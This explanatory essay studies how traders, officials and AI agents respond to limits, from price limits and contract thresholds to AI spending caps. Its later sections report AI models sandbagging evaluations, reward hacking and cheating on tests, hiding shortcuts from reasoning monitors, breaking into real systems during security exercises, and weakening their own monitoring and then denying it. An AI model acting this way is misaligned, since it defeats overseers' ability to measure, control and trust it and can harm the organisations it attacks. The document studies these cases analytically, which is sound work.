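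Wan and colleagues also looked at the last 100 trades before each time the price hit its limit. The average price change per trade grew as the limit approached and shrank only just before the hit. The same records can therefore show the price slowing down when measured over clock time but speeding up when measured per trade.

Several studies found no magnet effect. Kim and colleagues found none when they compared Chinese trading with and without price limits, although daily data like theirs can't show how prices move within a day. Sifat and Mohamad describe similar results for Spanish stocks and several futures markets, and Clapham also found no effect in Germany or Spain. In US Treasury bond futures, Arak and Cook found a mild repellent effect on mornings after large overnight price changes. Sifat and Mohamad caution that results for futures may not apply to shares, because futures traders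 can often switch to a close substitute, which gives them less reason to hurry.

Of the 33 studies in Sifat and Mohamad's table, 21 found a magnet effect and 12 did not. The type of data doesn't explain the disagreement. Among studies that used intraday prices, 14 of 21 found the effect, and among those that used end-of-day prices, 7 of 12 did. Of the nine studies of mainland China, four found the effect and five did not. These counts can mislead because many of the studies cover the same exchanges, use the same methods and lack the same comparisons. Sifat and Mohamad considered the question far from settled.

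### Fear, strategy and missing buyers

If prices accelerate towards a limit, the direction may help explain why. Traders who fear that a limit will stop them from trading should hurry to trade near both limits, while speculators who can't easily sell short have a reason to push prices only upwards. Cho, Russell and colleagues found a clear effect at Taiwan's upper limit and a weak one at the lower, which fits deliberate pushing better. In Malaysia the effect was stronger at the lower limit, which fits the fear of being unable to trade better. Neither pattern is conclusive, since upward and downward moves also differ in other ways.

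Even without fear or manipulation, traders can have a good reason to hurry. Wan and colleagues found that when a stock closed at its upper limit, the next day's opening price was higher 79.4 per cent of the time. After a close at the lower limit, it was lower 85.8 per cent of the time. Traders who know this will want to buy before a stock reaches its upper limit, because sellers may disappear once it does. *Heating and Cooling-off Effects of Price Limits* lists this tendency as one argument that prices accelerate towards a limit. It also suggests that prices could slow down because traders may not want to hold a risky position overnight.

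Prices can fall faster when buyers withdraw, even if nobody hurries to sell. In October 1997, a steep fall in the Dow Jones index set off a market-wide halt on the New York Stock Exchange. Sifat and Mohamad, citing a study by Goldstein and Kavajecz, report that in the nine minutes before the index neared the trigger, traders cancelled many of their standing offers to buy. A similar withdrawal might explain why volume fell before most of the halts in March 2020. But in China in January 2016, volume rose and the offers at the best prices didn't shrink, which looks more like a rush to trade.

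The evidence of deliberate strategy is strongest in Shenzhen, where the records identify groups of investors and the limit changed while little else was supposed to change. Elsewhere, researchers have had to infer motives from prices and orders. An investor who rushes to buy a stock that is up 9 per cent, just below a 10 per cent limit, may be afraid of missing out, want to push the price to the limit, or have heard good news.

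### US price bands and trading algorithms

US exchanges use much faster limits. Under the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) system, each stock has a price band around a recent reference price, set at 5 per cent either way for most larger stocks. A 15-second "limit state" begins when the best offer to buy reaches the upper band or the best offer to sell reaches the lower one (LULD Plan Operating Committee, *Annual Report for 2025*, 2026). If nobody accepts or cancels the offer within that time, trading in the stock stops for five minutes.

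In *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, published by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Hughes, Ritter and Zhang (2017) found that large, short-lived price swings were less frequent under this system than before individual stocks had any such limits. That suggests a benefit, but the two periods may have differed in other ways. The result also doesn't show how traders behave as a price nears its band. There could be fewer large swings because traders hold back or because the bands cut swings short.

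Sifat and Mohamad describe two US studies that disagree about how traders behave before a halt. Brogaard and Roshak followed the 2,000 largest US stocks before and after limits on individual stocks were introduced in 2010, and compared them with stocks outside the system. Their results suggested that informed traders held back near a limit to avoid triggering it, as in one of Subrahmanyam's models. Hautsch and Horvath found a magnet effect before trading pauses on Nasdaq between 2010 and 2014.

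Programs probably do much of the trading in a 15-second limit state, since people have little time to react. But none of the studies described here identifies algorithmic traders near a limit or observes the algorithms' decisions. In the Shenzhen records, accounts are sorted by wealth, with nothing to show whether a person or a program placed an order. Millisecond timestamps, like those from Malaysia, show when an order arrived but not how the trader chose it. Sifat and Mohamad found that researchers knew very little about whether high-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, strengthen or weaken the magnet effect.

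A program might trade faster near a price band because its code refers to the band, because it follows momentum, or because it reacts to other traders rushing. Records from an exchange that labels algorithmic orders could show what such programs did, but researchers would need the firm's code or decision logs, or an experiment that moved only the band, to find out whether the band influenced the programs.

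## Order splitting and other responses to size caps

A fund that wants to sell a million shares rarely sends a single order, even to an exchange with no cap on order size. A single order would use up the best offers to buy and then sell at lower and lower prices. To avoid this, trading algorithms cut large orders into pieces and send them over hours or days, so a stream of small orders is not evidence that anyone is avoiding a limit.

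### Splitting to get a better price

Traders who split an order have to decide how fast to sell. Selling quickly pushes the price down, while selling slowly leaves the trader holding shares whose price may change for other reasons. In *Optimal execution of portfolio transactions*, Almgren and Chriss looked for the schedules with the lowest expected cost at each level of risk.

The trader with 12,000 shares faces the same choice. As before, each thousand shares sold lowers the price by 10 cents, and the price recovers within the hour. Suppose the price also moves at random by about 50 cents an hour. The table shows the results of selling in equal pieces an hour apart. The last column gives the standard deviation of the trader's gain or loss from the random moves.

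| Pieces | Expected cost of pushing the price down | Typical gain or loss from random moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14,400 | $0 |
| 2 | $7,200 | $3,000 |
| 4 | $3,600 | $5,600 |
| 12 | $1,200 | $11,200 |

A trader who cares only about expected cost would choose twelve pieces, and a very cautious one would sell everything at once. Almgren and Chriss also include a permanent effect on the price, which splitting reduces much less.

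If an exchange caps orders at 10,000 shares, a trader who already splits 12,000 shares into four orders of 3,000 has no reason to change anything. The cap constrains only a trader who would have sent all 12,000 in one order. The exchange can't tell from its records whether a trader split an order because of the cap or would have split it anyway.

### Measuring bunching

Researchers get round this problem by studying many cases at once. They count the cases just inside a limit and compare the count with the number they would expect if the limit did not exist:

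bunching = (observed cases − expected cases) / expected cases

For example, imagine a town that must hold an open competition for every contract worth more than $50,000.

| Contract value | Observed | Expected without the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $35,000 to $40,000 | 80 | 80 |
| $40,000 to $45,000 | 70 | 70 |
| $45,000 to $50,000 | 90 | 60 |
| $50,000 to $55,000 | 36 | 50 |
| $55,000 to $60,000 | 40 | 40 |

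There are 90 contracts just below the threshold where 60 would be expected, so bunching is (90 − 60) / 60, or 0.5. That is 30 extra contracts, but only 14 are missing just above the threshold. Officials may have trimmed those 14 from, say, $52,000 to $49,000. The other 16 could be halves of eight contracts worth about $96,000 each, which would leave a gap much further up the scale.

The observed figures come from records, but someone has to estimate the expected ones. The usual method is to fit a smooth curve to the counts on either side of the threshold and read off its value in between. This assumes the counts would have been smooth without the threshold. But people like round numbers, and a town might sign many contracts for exactly $50,000 even without the threshold. If 75 contracts would have fallen in that band anyway, bunching is only 0.2. Records from before the threshold existed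 can give a better estimate, as long as the town's needs haven't changed since.

### Nasdaq's cap for small investors

The best-documented dispute over order splitting concerned Nasdaq's Small Order Execution System (SOES). The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which then ran Nasdaq, introduced SOES in 1984 so that members of the public could trade small amounts immediately at the best available price. The NASD's successor, the US broker regulator FINRA, still publishes the notices about SOES.

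According to FINRA's *Notice To Members 88-61*, dealers in Nasdaq's main stocks had to take part in its Small Order Execution System from June 1988. The maximum order size was 200, 500 or 1,000 shares, depending on the stock, and a dealer quoting the best price had to be ready to trade at least five times that amount. Anyone with a larger order had to trade elsewhere, and the rules barred anyone from splitting a larger order to fit under the maximum.

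Some customers who controlled several accounts made one decision to buy or sell, then placed a maximum-size order from each account. Each order was within the cap, but together they made a large trade on a system built for small investors. The NASD had already disciplined firms and individuals for splitting orders. In 1988 it announced that it would add together all orders that came from a "single investment decision", and would presume that trades within any five minutes, in accounts under the same person's control, came from one decision.

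A person was considered to control any account they could trade at their own discretion or under a power of attorney. For people who worked at brokerage firms, control also covered the accounts of close relatives, including parents-in-law and brothers-in-law.

The presumption replaced a question about the trader's intentions with one about the time between orders. A trader who waited six minutes between orders would avoid the presumption but would still be subject to the ban. A customer who bought 1,000 shares, saw some news and bought 1,000 more three minutes later would fall under the presumption, despite having made two decisions.

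Nasdaq dropped the presumption in January 1999. FINRA's *Notice to Members 99-21* explains that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, had objected to the lack of guidelines on how a trader could rebut the presumption. By then, dealers could also display the size they wanted to trade instead of a required minimum, which made it easier to limit their exposure. Splitting a 5,000-share order into five orders of 1,000 remained illegal. Nasdaq held that it was also still illegal to send 4,000 shares through another of its systems and the last 1,000 through SOES.

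The notices show that traders split orders because of the cap, since the NASD described the practice and punished it. They give no count of split orders, so nobody can calculate bunching from them.

### Trades too small to report

Some thresholds determine what other people can see. Until December 2013, the public record of US share trades left out trades of fewer than 100 shares, called odd lots. Market participants had long assumed that odd lots came from small investors and revealed little about future prices. But an investor with valuable information could keep a large purchase off the record by buying 99 shares at a time.

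O'Hara, Yao and Ye (2014), in *What's Not There*, found that odd lots made up 24 per cent of trades in the median stock in their sample and at least 60 per cent in some stocks. Odd lots also contributed 35 per cent of price discovery, the process by which trading brings new information into prices. O'Hara and colleagues considered this consistent with informed traders using odd lots to avoid detection.

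Traders had other reasons to use odd lots. O'Hara, Yao and Ye point out in a 2011 version of their paper that algorithms routinely cut orders into small pieces, and that 100 shares of Google then cost $50,000 or more, so many buyers may have wanted fewer. High-frequency traders were more likely than others to trade in odd lots. In the 120 stocks studied, odd lots rose from about 14 per cent of trades in January 2008 to more than a fifth by the end of 2009. The reporting rule did not change in that time, so something else must explain the growth.

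The study therefore shows how much trading took place below the threshold, but not how much of it was there because of the threshold. A better test would compare trading before and after December 2013, when odd-lot trades became public. Traders who used odd lots to hide lost that advantage, while those who used them to reduce costs kept theirs.

### Dealers who quote the minimum

European dealers faced a minimum quote size instead of a maximum. A *systematic internaliser* is an investment firm that regularly trades shares with its clients from its own holdings, outside an exchange. EU law requires these firms to publish the prices at which they will trade, so that investors can compare them. The requirement applied to trades up to a "standard market size" for each share, but a firm could choose to quote for as little as 10 per cent of that size.

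Firms chose to quote at the 10 per cent minimum. ESMA's Securities and Markets Stakeholder Group, in its *SMSG advice to ESMA on its Third consultation Package* (2024), blamed this choice for the market's low transparency, though it noted that the small quotes met the legal requirements. The group gave no figures on how many firms quoted at the minimum.

These firms lost little business by quoting small sizes. If the standard size was 1,000 shares, a firm could publish a price for 100. When a client asked for 600, the firm could still trade all 600 at that price, but it was obliged to trade only 100 and could decide on the other 500 after seeing the order. A firm that had quoted for 600 would have committed itself in advance to trading them all.

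These dealers were quoting at the minimum size. The law was meant to show investors more prices, but it also specified the smallest quote that would comply. Lawmakers have since instructed ESMA to redefine both the standard size and the minimum. If firms would still prefer to quote for less than the new minimum, the theory of binding limits predicts that they will cluster at that minimum.

### Public contracts just under a threshold

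Government purchasing provides better data because officials have to record every contract. In July 2006, the Czech Republic introduced a simpler procedure for contracts below certain values, which let officials invite at least five firms of their choice instead of opening the bidding to everyone. Officials also estimated each contract's value themselves.

Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found that contracts bunched just below the new thresholds, more so for construction and services than for goods. Among the manipulated contracts, the winner was three times as likely to be an anonymous firm, one that could hide its owners.

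In a 2015 draft, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, Palguta and Pertold measured this in records of more than 45,000 purchases from 2005 to 2010. For construction, they fitted a smooth curve to estimate that about 186 contracts would fall in the last 750,000 crowns (about $37,500) below the threshold, and found 581 more than that. Bunching in the sense used here was therefore about 3.1, compared with about 1.0 for services and 0.7 for goods. The draft's figures are three times as large because they divide the excess by the average for a band of 250,000 crowns, a third of the width.

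Palguta and Pertold then compared the years before and after the reform to account for round numbers and other lasting habits. The estimates shrank but remained substantial. In construction, the excess did not appear until 2007 and was still at the threshold in 2010, even though prices had changed. If the government had needed many projects of a particular kind, inflation should have moved the peak.

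The draft lists three possible motives. An official may want to save the public body time and money, avoid effort, or steer the contract to an ally. All three lead to bunching. The anonymous winners suggest the third motive, because neither saving time nor saving money explains why officials would prefer firms with hidden owners. But this evidence is indirect, and a hidden owner isn't proof of a corrupt deal.

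Officials in Colombia also keep contracts under thresholds, with less apparent harm. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, used national records from 2018 to March 2024. Colombian law sets thresholds according to each public body's budget, so similar bodies on either side of a budget cut-off face different limits. The researchers could therefore check that contracts clustered below each body's own threshold.

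Ivars and Olave Cruz distinguished contract shifting, in which an official lowers a contract's estimated value, from contract splitting, in which the official divides it into several contracts. To find split contracts, they searched for purchases by the same body with similar types, dates, values and durations. Shifting was the main response at the lower threshold, while splitting seemed to be the main one at the higher threshold. A possible explanation from their model is that every extra contract requires another auction, which isn't worth the trouble if each piece has to be very small. The trader with 12,000 shares faced the same trade-off when deciding whether to place a second order.

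At the lower threshold, manipulation had no effect on the number of bids or on how often the same firms won, and the government paid less. The results may differ from the Czech ones because officials gain different things by staying below the threshold. Czech officials could choose the bidders, while Colombian officials get a simpler auction but still can't choose who bids.

Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues (2022) found bunching in Italian public works contracts under administrations led by appointed officials, but not under those led by elected ones. The manipulation reduced the number of bidders, but had mixed effects on discounts and positive effects on other outcomes. Bunching therefore shows that officials respond to a threshold, but not that the public is worse off as a result.

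### Adding up the pieces

The usual defence against splitting is to apply the limit to the total. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, and must add together the cash a customer deposits in one day. A person with $18,000 could still avoid the report by depositing $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday. Dividing deposits for this purpose is a crime called *structuring*, even if the money is honestly earned. A shop that takes $9,000 in cash every day can legally make the same deposits because it isn't dividing the money to avoid a report.

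A longer counting period would catch someone who holds back part of the money and deposits it on a later day, but it would also catch many more shops with ordinary cash deposits. Under US law, the test is why the person divided the money, which a bank can't tell from its records.

Under US government purchase card rules, whether a purchase counts as split depends on what the buyer knew. *Split Purchases* defines a split purchase as the intentional breaking down of a "known requirement" to stay within a limit. An office that orders ten chairs today and discovers tomorrow that it needs ten more has made two purchases, but if it knew from the start that it needed twenty, it has split one. An auditor applying this test needs emails or meeting notes as well as receipts.

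Other rules also cover results. A December 2025 Federal Register notice about a Nasdaq rule against splitting options orders quotes an older FINRA rule, which covers conduct with "the intent or effect" of splitting an order. The primary purpose of the split still matters under the FINRA rule.

Adding up the parts also does not prevent people from shifting the total below the cap. Czech officials had to estimate the value of a whole project rather than each contract within it, so they could not get under the threshold by splitting the project into several contracts. They could still write down a lower estimate for the project.

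The enforcer also has to know who is behind each item. A broker that splits a client's order can easily count the pieces, but an exchange that receives pieces from five brokers can't connect them unless each one carries the client's identity.

A limit per person does little if new identities are cheap. Suppose an exchange lets each customer sell 1,000 shares a day, and the trader with 12,000 shares can open accounts in other names for $20 each. For $220, the trader can open eleven extra accounts and sell all the shares in one day. Computer scientists use the term *Sybil attack* for defeating a rule with many false identities. If each account cost $2,000, a trader with the profits in the earlier example would open only nine extra accounts and sell 10,000 shares. At $11,000 an account, even one extra account would lose money. Identity checks help mainly by making extra accounts more expensive.

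Until 2014, Czech law let companies issue shares that belonged to whoever held the certificates. Palguta and Pertold note that nobody registered the holders, and that even the companies didn't know who owned them. A limit on the contracts going to any one owner would have been almost impossible to enforce.

Splitting orders across accounts does not evade a limit on the party that receives them. Dealers in SOES were obliged to trade only up to a multiple of the maximum order size, which capped their exposure, and every order counted towards that limit, whoever had sent it. FINRA's *Notice To Members 94-1* describes a one-year trial, starting in January 1994, that cut the multiple from five to two and the maximum order from 1,000 shares to 500. A trader with fifty accounts could not force a dealer past the limit, but could use all of it. Until the dealer renewed its quote, nothing was then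 left for the small investors the system was meant to serve.

### AI agents with spending caps

Companies have begun to give AI agents money or computing budgets, under caps like those for human employees. An AI agent here is a language model that can take actions such as buying goods or running programs. Most of the evidence comes from tests, and it points more to careless overspending than to deliberate splitting.

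In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), 22 agent set-ups filled shopping baskets in 291 tasks. When the request included a maximum price, 85 per cent of the answers kept to it, but only 49 per cent fell in the intended range when the request was to spend "around" a certain amount. The agents often spent too little on these requests, and seem to have treated the target as a cap and left a margin below it.

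Ramp tested a different kind of cap in *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*. The company sells spending controls to businesses, so it has an interest in the result. It gave coding agents a budget of 50,000 tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and showed them a running count. A task would fail if the agent went over budget. In more than 14,000 messages, the agents never mentioned the budget, and neither their token use nor their success rate changed noticeably.

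Ramp then made the agent decide, on reaching the limit, whether to extend its own budget. It extended the budget 97 per cent of the time when continuing was the default and 79 per cent when the choice was neutral. The agent had been told to finish the task, gained nothing by stopping and could raise the cap without penalty. One would expect an optimiser to choose the extension under those conditions, so a cap of this kind doesn't limit its spending.

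Several agents can together exceed a shared cap while each stays within its own limit. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a company in which five agents, with roles such as support and billing, dealt with the same customer one after another. Each agent could approve compensation up to its own limit and had to ask a finance agent for more, and company policy also capped the total for each customer. Across the simulated workflows, they found that agents repeatedly broke company-wide rules through actions that each seemed reasonable on their own.

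Ma and colleagues describe agents that breached a cap through separate payment decisions, not through a plan to get round it. In the accounts, these payments look the same as one large payment that someone has split. The agents could look up earlier payments to the customer, so they had access to the information needed to calculate the total. A payment system that checked the running total before releasing any money would stop any excess, whatever the agents intended.

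A cap on total spending still doesn't cover everything an employer cares about. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within a company card's limit while exceeding its authority to buy. For example, an agent permitted to spend $500 on a flight might spend $400 on a hotel.

Identity is also harder to establish for agents than for employees. An operator can start another copy of an agent in seconds, so a cap on each agent is only as reliable as the operator's count of them. If each agent counts as a separate customer, one owner could spread cash or payments across any number of agents. Applying the cap to each owner's total would prevent this, provided somebody verifies who the owner is.

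An agent can also split a payment openly, in a way that serves the rule's purpose. *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (2026) demonstrates a system for payments in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency. Buyers must show where their money came from when a payment exceeds a set amount. For these payments, a compliance agent proposes a split in two. The seller receives the part that already meets the conditions. The system locks up the rest, and the agent releases it only after the buyer provides the evidence.

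## Language models and agents told of a limit

Ramp told its coding agents about their token budgets, and the agents ignored them. Other researchers have tested more carefully how language models respond to limits they can read. In some tests, scoring above a stated threshold has a consequence that the model might try to avoid. In others, the instructions forbid a shortcut, and the researchers count how often the model takes it anyway. Companies have also reported incidents in which agents crossed limits, though it is often unclear whether the agent recognised the limit.

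### Scoring low to avoid a consequence

A model that deliberately scores below its ability is *sandbagging*. Meinke, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, tested for this in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). They told six models that their goal was to advance mathematical research, then gave them multiplication problems. Before answering, each model read in the documentation that the developers would remove its arithmetic ability if it scored above 50 per cent. In a control version, the models had a reason to do well. Three of the six scored significantly lower with the warning than in the control version.

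| Model | Score with a reason to do well | Score with a reason to do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 20% |
| o1 | 82% | 62% |

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from well above the 50 per cent threshold to below it, ending up 16 points under. It had little reason to score closer to the threshold, since its goal put no value on extra correct answers. Claude 3 Opus scored below 50 per cent even when it had a reason to do well, so it was already within the limit. It lowered its score anyway, perhaps because it didn't know how many answers it was getting wrong.

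The average score for o1 stayed above the 50 per cent threshold. It may have misjudged how many mistakes to make, or sandbagged in only some runs. For example, if it scored 82 per cent in half its runs and 42 per cent in the rest, the average would be 62 per cent. Only the individual run scores would show whether some of them bunched below 50 per cent.

The researchers had also supplied a motive by giving the models a goal. Without that goal, the two Claude models still scored lower under the threat, but o1 did not.

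Apollo Research later worked with OpenAI on a remedy. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles against deception before acting. They then ran 26 tests for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. These figures cover many kinds of deception, so they don't give a separate rate for sandbagging.

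The trained models also wrote more often that they might be in a test, and Schoen and colleagues found that this belief itself made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model thinks the situation is real.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, matters to developers because a model that hides a dangerous ability looks safer than it is. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers sandbagging in its assessment of whether the model could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

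### Forbidden shortcuts

Sandbagging means doing worse than one can, but models more often have a reason to get a high score without doing the work. A model asked to make a program faster, for instance, might tamper with the measurement of the program's speed. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, documented such cheating in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (Von Arx, Chan and Barnes, 2025). OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30 per cent) at one set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7 per cent) at a broader set of software tasks.

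METR also asked o3 ten times whether this sort of behaviour was what the user wanted, and it answered no each time, so it could evidently recognise the purpose of the task when asked. Clearer instructions made little difference in the task where METR tried them. Even when the prompt asked o3 to use the intended method, it cheated in most attempts.

In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini measured cheating without having to judge each case. They took ordinary programming tasks and changed the automatic tests to contradict the written description, so a program could pass only by violating the description. In the strictest version of the prompt, they told the model to stop and report any such contradiction it found.

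The table gives the cheating rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.

| Change | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest instead of loosest prompt, short tasks | 92% | 1% |
| Strictest instead of loosest prompt, tasks in large software projects | 66% | 54% |
| Adding a formal way to hand the task to a person, large projects | 54% | 9% |

Clearer instructions almost eliminated cheating in the short tasks but did much less in the large projects. In those projects, a formal option to hand the task over had a larger effect, even though the strict prompt had already told the model to stop. The model may have had little incentive to stop while passing the tests was the only recognised way to finish, and handing the task over may have given it a permitted alternative to cheating.

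Developers run similar tests before they release a model. Anthropic (2025) gave Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 a set of impossible programming tasks and reported the results in their system card, a document describing how the company tested them. The original card gave incorrect figures for these tasks, and Anthropic corrected them in September 2025.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results from Google's safety report. The run was small and was not used to train any production model.

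| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | up 26% |
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61 per cent fall is in how often the words appeared, not in how many shortcuts the model discussed. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the first row. The number it didn't mention would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A developer who monitored the model by counting suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased.

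Google also looked at a comparable run after hiding the reasoning, so that the penalty no longer applied to it. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall.

The model learned to stop mentioning its shortcuts without being told to, and it needn't have planned this. Training makes penalised reasoning less likely, so shortcuts taken without comment gradually become more common than shortcuts that are explained. Google wanted to discourage the shortcut, but the penalty also applied to describing it, so the nearest unblocked strategy was to take the shortcut without describing it. Dragan and Popa give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

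A model's reasoning can become misleading even without a penalty aimed at cheating. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained open models on tasks where cheating earned reward. When they added a penalty for drifting from the original model, the trained model learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. The original model would have written similar reasoning, so keeping it may have been the easiest way to limit the penalty.

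Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had an accident similar to Google's. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a fraction of the company's training runs had mistakenly included the models' written reasoning. The company had also tried to reward honesty during training, and one model responded by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of that model's training because of this and other signs of gaming.

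Later that year, Anthropic added a monitor to its riskier training environments to detect models trying to escape. The company modified the monitor to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it. An agent in training can adapt to a monitor, as agents behind safety shields adapted to their filters, so how a developer responds to an alarm can affect whether later alarms are reliable.

### A limit stated as a fact

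In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January 2026. All four happened during security exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

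The statement "You do not have internet access" describes the exercise but does not forbid anything. A model that finds a working connection may infer that the statement is wrong or that the connection is part of the simulation, and in either case it has no instruction to stop.

Anthropic nevertheless attributed the incidents partly to the models. Its preliminary investigation found signs of motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted evidence of the real internet so that they could keep believing they were in a simulation. It also found recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. But the company accepted that the exercise had contributed. The false statement may have made the models doubt that the systems were real, and one fictional target shared its name with a real website.

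Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and to list the permitted targets and actions. Testers should also confirm that every challenge can be solved, because agents given an unsolvable one often look for other ways to complete it. These exercises may be especially likely to cause trouble, since they reward persistence and creativity in getting past obstacles.

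Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a research model that couldn't reach its fictional target searched roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. During part of the run, it realised that it was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise and ended its attack there, apparently for that reason.

In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and that its actions affected real people and organisations. In all these incidents, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models, so the results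 may not apply to the versions most people use.

### Working around a restriction

Agents also cross limits during ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case in which Claude

- ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw;
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have;
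- reached data that required an access token or a fee;
- got round the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases did minimal harm and were much less serious than the earlier security incidents. In most of them, Claude couldn't finish the task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. The last two kinds are closest to the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument, because a restriction blocked the direct method and Claude found another way to get the same result.

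According to a Korean summary on the PyTorchKR forum (2026), Anthropic thought it might have avoided some of these failures by stating the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries clearly. But people give agents vague tasks every day, so the company also relies on training and automated monitoring. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could check its security and monitoring.

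OpenAI's disclosure that month concerned limits on the agents themselves. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent later denied having done so. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the agents were working on internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not consider these its most severe incidents.

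OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Misreading the instructions could explain the weakened monitoring, but it explains the denial less well, because an agent that believed it had permission had no obvious reason to hide what it had done. The denial could still have been a mistake, since language models sometimes give wrong accounts of their own earlier actions.

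### Four explanations for crossing a limit

An agent that crosses a limit may not know about it, may misunderstand it, may care more about finishing the task, or may be adapting to it strategically. The same action can fit all four explanations, but they predict different responses when the task changes.

| Explanation | What the agent knows | What should change its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | That the action is possible, but not that a rule forbids it | Stating the rule |
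| Misreading | The words of the rule, but not what they cover | Clearer wording |
| Over-persistence | The rule, but it gives finishing the task more weight | A task it can finish, or an accepted way to give up |
| Strategic adaptation | The rule and the consequences of crossing it | Different consequences |

The experiment by Meinke and colleagues is the best test of strategic adaptation, because both versions gave the models the same kind of arithmetic and differed only in the consequences of a high score. *ImpossibleBench* helps distinguish misreading from over-persistence. GPT-5 almost stopped cheating on short tasks when the instructions became clearer, which suggests that it had misread the looser instructions or given them too little weight. In large projects, it often cheated despite the clearest wording but did so much less when it could hand the task over, which looks more like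 over-persistence.

The answers o3 gave METR are less conclusive. They make missing knowledge an unlikely explanation, but a model can answer a direct question correctly even if that question did not come up in its reasoning during the task.

Nobody has varied the real incidents in the same way, so the explanations for them are less certain. In the four security incidents, the models lacked a clear prohibition and seemed too willing to do harm to complete the task. Anthropic's investigators planned to rerun the models with targeted changes to the environment, which could show how much each factor mattered. If a model stops once the prompt forbids internet access, the main problem was probably that it didn't know about the limit, but a clearer prompt won't be enough for a model that carries on.

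A model may adapt strategically to finish the user's task, even if it has no aims of its own. Anthropic uses the term *agentic misalignment* for cases in which a model follows its own motivation against the user's instructions, for example to protect another model. By contrast, Axios noted that the models in the security incidents at both Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to stay focused on their assigned tasks.

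Training may explain why some models persist for so long. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, then placed it in simulations based partly on the real incidents. The model broke out of its simulated test environment, attacked other simulated systems, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. The same model did not go as far before this training, nor did several of the company's public models.

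This result supports Anthropic's suspicion that flawed training environments contributed to the real incidents. In a review in spring 2026, the company flagged more than 10 per cent of its environments for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. The experiment shows that heavy training on such environments can make a model reckless, but the company's ordinary models had received much less of that training. Anthropic doesn't regard cheating in training as the only cause of the incidents.

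### How often agents stop

To find out how often agents respect a limit, researchers need to know how many met one, and incident reports rarely include that number. The British test comes closest, with 9 unsanctioned runs out of 43, or 21 per cent. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent. In the other 34 runs, the model may have shown restraint, but it may also have solved the challenge within its scope or failed before it had any reason to go further.

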